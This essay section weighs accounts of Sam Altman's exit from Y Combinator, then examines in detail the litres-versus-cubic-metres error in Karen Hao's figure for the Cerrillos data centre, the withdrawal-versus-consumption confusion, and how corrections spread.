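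Farrow and Marantz write that by 2018 several partners at Y Combinator were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Graham. Graham and Jessica Livingston, his wife and co-founder, then apparently had a frank conversation with Altman. Afterwards Graham began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting. The article says Graham once told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham denies that he and Livingston removed Altman because the partners distrusted him. He says Livingston told Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that they would have been happy for him to stay.

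As far as the article shows, only Graham, Livingston and Altman took part in the frank conversation, so the partners probably know about it from what Graham told them. At least one other person, whom the article doesn't name, heard the remark about lying. Graham remembers a partner saying, after Altman resigned, that he and some others had been unhappy. Graham says he replied that Altman had claimed all the partners were happy, so Altman was either out of touch or lying. If this was the same conversation, either the witness forgot half of what Graham said or Graham has since softened his account.

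Everyone involved has something to gain. Graham chose Altman to run the firm and would look foolish if he had chosen a liar. The partners who complained had been unhappy under Altman, and Altman, who says he didn't resist leaving, has a reputation to protect. The most believable statements are therefore those that don't help the speaker. Graham concedes that some partners were unhappy and that he should have asked them directly, so that part is probably true.

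The documents show only that the plan changed. In May 2019 a post on Y Combinator's blog said Altman was becoming chairman. A few months later the post said instead that he had stepped away from any formal position, and that line was later removed. A 2021 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman, which Altman says he didn't learn until much later. These records are consistent with either Altman being forced out or careless paperwork.

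Other reporting partly supports Graham's explanation. Hagey reports that Livingston was hurt by how much time Altman was spending on OpenAI, and The Economist says she and Graham grew frustrated with it. Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's board supports the other side, but it repeats hearsay he had never checked, so it isn't independent confirmation.

It therefore seems likely that Graham and Livingston pressed Altman to choose, and that some partners were glad to see him go. Mowshowitz argues that Graham's denial doesn't contradict the article. That is true of the pressure, since Graham told the magazine that he and Livingston could only apply "moral pressure", but Graham does reject the article's explanation for it. Daring Fireball notes that Graham has conspicuously avoided saying Altman is honest, though Graham could have many reasons for not saying so.

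The date of the conversation would be better evidence. Graham says it took place when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, in March 2019, but the partners had reportedly complained by 2018. If an email showed that Graham and Livingston asked Altman to leave in 2018, the for-profit arm could not have been the reason.

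## What have these works got wrong, and how were errors corrected?

The best-documented mistake in these works is a figure in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. She wrote that the data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. With the right units, the two amounts are almost the same. Readers can check this because Hao printed her calculation in the endnotes.

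### Litres and cubic metres

Google told Chile's environmental agency that the data centre could use 169 litres of water a second, which comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year if it drew water at that rate all year. Hao compared this with a document from SMAPA, the municipal water service, which listed residents' household use in 2019 as 5,097,946.72 litres. She divided the data centre's annual total by the residents' and got 1,045.

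Andy Masley (2025) calculated in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that each resident would have had about 0.2 litres of water a day, too little to live on, since an adult needs at least two litres just to drink. He guessed that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres, which hold 1,000 litres each, and he was right. The residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres, or about 159 litres each per day, and the ratio was 1.045.

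Hao (2025) published the correction on her website on 17 December, about a month after first replying to Masley. She explained that SMAPA had labelled cubic metres as litres, but took full responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. She now writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year.

Hao wrote in a comment under Masley's post that the figure had seemed strange before the book came out, so the Chilean journalist working with her asked SMAPA whether the units were wrong. SMAPA never answered. Hao and the journalist then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the numbers. This was a weak check, because those people probably knew more about the protests than about the area's water accounts.

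Four fact-checkers also reviewed the draft. Checkers normally compare a text with its source, and here the two matched. To catch the mistake, somebody had to doubt the source and keep doubting it after SMAPA did not reply.

### Why Masley's ratio is 0.22

Masley accused Hao of exaggerating by a factor of 4,500, not 1,000. The difference comes from a disagreement about how much water the data centre would have used. Both treat 169 litres a second as the maximum Google could draw. Masley argues that companies apply for enough water to run every server on the hottest days, but normally use much less. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw about the same amount but used only 20% of it.

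He estimated that the Chilean data centre would use a million gallons a day by rounding up from this one comparison. He calculated that this would add 3% to demand on a municipal system serving about 650,000 people, as much as 19,500 people use. His ratio of 0.22 seems to be 19,500 divided by the 88,000 residents of Cerrillos.

| Calculation | Data centre's yearly use | Ratio to residents' use |
|---|---|---|
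| Hao's first edition | 5.33 billion litres | 1,045 |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion litres | 1.045 |
| Masley's estimate | 1.77 billion litres | 0.22 |
| Masley's daily figure, recalculated | 1.39 billion litres | 0.27 |

The last row is necessary because Masley also made a mistake. A million gallons is about 3.8 million litres, which over 365 days comes to 1.39 billion litres, not 1.77 billion. Dividing the correct total by the residents' household use gives 0.27. His ratio was lower, despite the inflated total, because he compared the data centre with everything the municipal system supplies, which probably includes water for businesses.

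Hao kept the permitted figure because scientists don't agree on how much to discount such figures for a building that hasn't been built, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to let three existing data centres use 48% more water.

Regulators have to plan for the maximum, so Hao's figure is reasonable to report. But her new sentence doesn't tell readers that the figure is a maximum, and the sentence is true only if the data centre runs very close to that limit all year. If the data centre averaged less than about 162 litres a second, the residents would use more water than it did. Masley's estimate is probably closer to what would have happened, though one site in Oregon is weak evidence for a precise ratio.

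### Whose water, and which plan?

Chilean records also conflict with the book on where the water would have come from, which neither Hao's correction nor Masley's calculation addresses. In the book, Google would have taken it directly from the public supply in Cerrillos. According to *ORD. N° 158* (Ríos, 2020), a letter from the regional director of Chile's water authority, the company behind the project held rights to pump up to 228 litres a second from three wells and planned to use 169. It had transferred those rights from four other wells in the same aquifer.

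Ríos found no sign that the earlier owners had left the rights unused, so the project might not have increased the total pumped from the aquifer. But he warned that pumping at the new site would lower the water in other people's wells, and he called the company's information deficient. The book's description is therefore imprecise at best, though residents had reason to worry about an aquifer they shared.

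The plan had also changed three years before the book came out. In February 2022 Google proposed cooling the servers with air, which would end its use of the wells. In June the environmental agency decided that the change needed no new assessment, and the municipality of Cerrillos then dropped its lawsuit, according to Chile's Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), an environmental court. One resident continued the case. According to WIRED, Google paused and then halted the project in 2024, after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

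The figure of 169 litres a second therefore fairly describes the plan that alarmed activists in 2019, but Google had dropped that plan by the time Hao's readers saw the figure. The company changed the design while lawsuits were pending, so local resistance may have achieved more than readers would infer from the figure.

### Taking water and using it up

Hao's other correction concerns the whole AI industry's water use. The first edition said that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, half as much as the UK consumes. She took the figures from a 2023 paper by Li, Yang and colleagues. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* had estimated how much water would be withdrawn, which includes water that is later returned to its source.

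*Water withdrawal* is the water people take from a river, lake or aquifer, including any they return. *Water consumption* is the part they don't return, mostly because it evaporates. Li and colleagues projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 billion to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027, the source of the trillions of gallons. In the next sentence, they projected that it would consume 0.38 billion to 0.60 billion, about 9% as much.

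The gap is so large because most of the water never enters a data centre. Power stations take in water for cooling and discharge most of it. For each kilowatt-hour of electricity, American power stations withdraw about 43.8 litres on average and consume 3.1. The researchers estimated that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's American data centres consumed 5.4 million litres, of which only 700,000 evaporated on site.

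Just before giving the global total, the original paragraph also stressed that data centres often need drinking water, so a reader could easily conclude that AI would use up more than a trillion gallons of drinking water. Hao replaced "consume" with "use", changed the comparison to water withdrawn in the UK, and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity. The new version is accurate, but it still leaves out the much smaller amount that AI would consume, and many readers will probably take "use" to mean "consume".

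Experts disagree about whether to count the water used by power stations. Li and colleagues include it because data centres cause the demand for electricity. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a recent study of AI and water, told WIRED he increasingly thinks it should be left out, because people seldom count it for other industries. That is a choice about method, and "consume" is the wrong word for water that power stations return, whichever method is used.

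Masley made mistakes here as well. He says Li and colleagues projected that AI data centres would consume 150 billion to 280 billion litres, but that range covers all American data centres in 2028, including those that do no AI work. He also wrote that Microsoft's data centres in Iowa had used as much water in a month of training GPT-4 as 14 acres of corn, because he took a tenth of an inch of water over an acre to be 27,154 gallons, which is the volume of a full inch. He has since changed the comparison to about 70 acres. Neither mistake makes Hao's original claims correct.

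### How much of the book depended on the number?

Cerrillos is the book's main example of a data centre threatening a community's water, in a chapter that also describes torture and plunder under colonial rule. Masley argued that if the data centre would have used a modest share of the local water and paid taxes in return, residents were being offered an ordinary trade and the chapter's central story was false.

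The other answer is that the book's comparison of AI companies to empires rests on many kinds of evidence. Water is only one of the resources in the passage that Democracy Now! quoted, and the water figures have no bearing on what OpenAI's contractor paid workers in Nairobi. Molly Taft of WIRED added that a single building asking for more water than all of a town's residents use is "still nothing to sneeze at", especially during a drought.

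Both answers are partly right. The book's main argument still holds, because Hao can remove the number without losing her evidence about labour, data or secrecy, but the chapter's argument is weaker without it. If a factory needed a thousand times as much water as the people living around it, almost nobody would require further argument. If it needs about the same amount, or a quarter as much, readers have to know how scarce the water is, who else uses it and what residents get in return.

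Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, and Hao is very critical of that movement, but his objection was about arithmetic and she accepted it. His view of the book has since softened. In the podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he said he didn't mean that the rest of the book was bad, and that he too worried about AI labs behaving as if they had imperial ambitions.

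Less than a year after his public written exchange with Hao, he also gave an inaccurate account of how the error happened. He said she emailed the city and somebody lazy sent back a number. Hao says the figure came from a freedom of information request, and that SMAPA ignored her collaborator's later question about units. Her account is more reliable because she was involved and quoted the document.

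### Errors, memories and interpretations

The Cerrillos ratio was a *factual error*, because it had one correct value that anyone with the right units could calculate. Walter Isaacson's date for the quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page is probably another, because the party where they quarrelled took place on one date, even if people remember it differently.

A *contested memory* is harder to correct. Dario Amodei claims that Altman denied the Microsoft contract contained a merger clause, and Altman says he doesn't remember doing so. The New Yorker couldn't settle the matter, so it printed both accounts, which is all a careful publication can do without a recording or another witness.

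A *disputed interpretation* can remain even after people agree on the facts. Hao and Masley now agree on how much water the residents of Cerrillos used and how much Google could have drawn. She still sees a powerful company extracting a poorer community's resources, while he sees an industry offering tax revenue in exchange for water. More data on taxes and the aquifer would help, but readers would still have to decide how much say residents should have.

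Many complaints from people in these works mix the categories. Keach Hagey wrote that Ilya Sutskever had expected employees to cheer Altman's firing. Sutskever's denial makes this doubtful but doesn't prove it false, because he was recalling his own thoughts almost two years later, after the firing had gone badly. Graham's objection to The New Yorker's article is partly about a remembered conversation and partly about motives. Altman's public reply to the same article attacked its tone but didn't identify a factual error.

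Scott Alexander's complaint about Cade Metz's 2021 article in The New York Times is mainly about interpretation. Metz was right that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, so there was no false statement to correct. An editor could have added a sentence saying what the two men agreed about, but newspapers rarely correct that kind of omission.

Sebastian Mallaby doesn't appear to have published any correction to *The Infinity Machine*. Most published objections concern his judgement. The Critic, for example, accused him of leaving out doubts about Hassabis. Mustafa Suleyman also remembers his own departure from DeepMind differently. But a lack of corrections is poor evidence that a book is accurate. *Empire of AI* had been on sale for about six months and had nearly a thousand Amazon reviews before Masley publicly questioned a figure that implied people lived on less than a glass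 of water a day. The same caution applies to the books by Parmy Olson, Hagey and Kevin Roose, whether or not anyone has challenged them.

Errors are also more likely to be corrected in claims that readers can check. Masley could find Hao's mistake because Hao had printed both numbers and the division. Nobody can do the same for a boardroom conversation that an author reconstructed from anonymous interviews. A book with a published correction may therefore be more reliable than one without, if its author gave readers more to check and then admitted the mistake.

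### Where the correction didn't reach

Hao sent the new wording to her publisher, which can use it in later printings. People who already own the hardback or borrow it from a library will still read the old wording, and they are unlikely to look for a correction on her website.

Copies of the claim published by other people are even harder to correct. Three days after the book came out, Hao told Hendrix that Google had proposed to consume more than a thousand times as much water as the residents typically would. In June 2026, six months after the correction, the transcript of their conversation still had no note about the mistake. She had also written in The Atlantic that AI could cause data centres to "suck up" the trillions of gallons, although most of that water would go through power stations. Her December post announced changes only to the book.

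An outlet that repeats an interviewee's number often doesn't know that the number has changed, and nobody is responsible for telling it. Writers did spread the correction when they had a reason to discuss it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, whose author respects Hao, called the original claim perhaps the highest-profile debunked claim about AI and water. But people who read such articles are already interested in the argument, unlike many of those who heard the original claim.

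Vague versions last longer because they contain nothing definite to correct. Two weeks after Hao's post, The Intercept (2026) introduced an interview with her by saying that she reveals AI's "extreme water usage". The confusion between withdrawal and consumption has also continued in research unconnected to her book. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, compares the water that AI could withdraw with the water that Denmark and the UK consume. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) calls the same withdrawal amount AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues say normally means consumption.

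Masley's post has a similar problem. The day after Hao's correction, he added a note at the top praising her for being direct and fixing the two main errors, but he left the original text below it, including the claim that her figure was 4,500 times too high. Someone who quotes that number today repeats a real thousandfold error multiplied by Masley's guess about how much water Google would have used.
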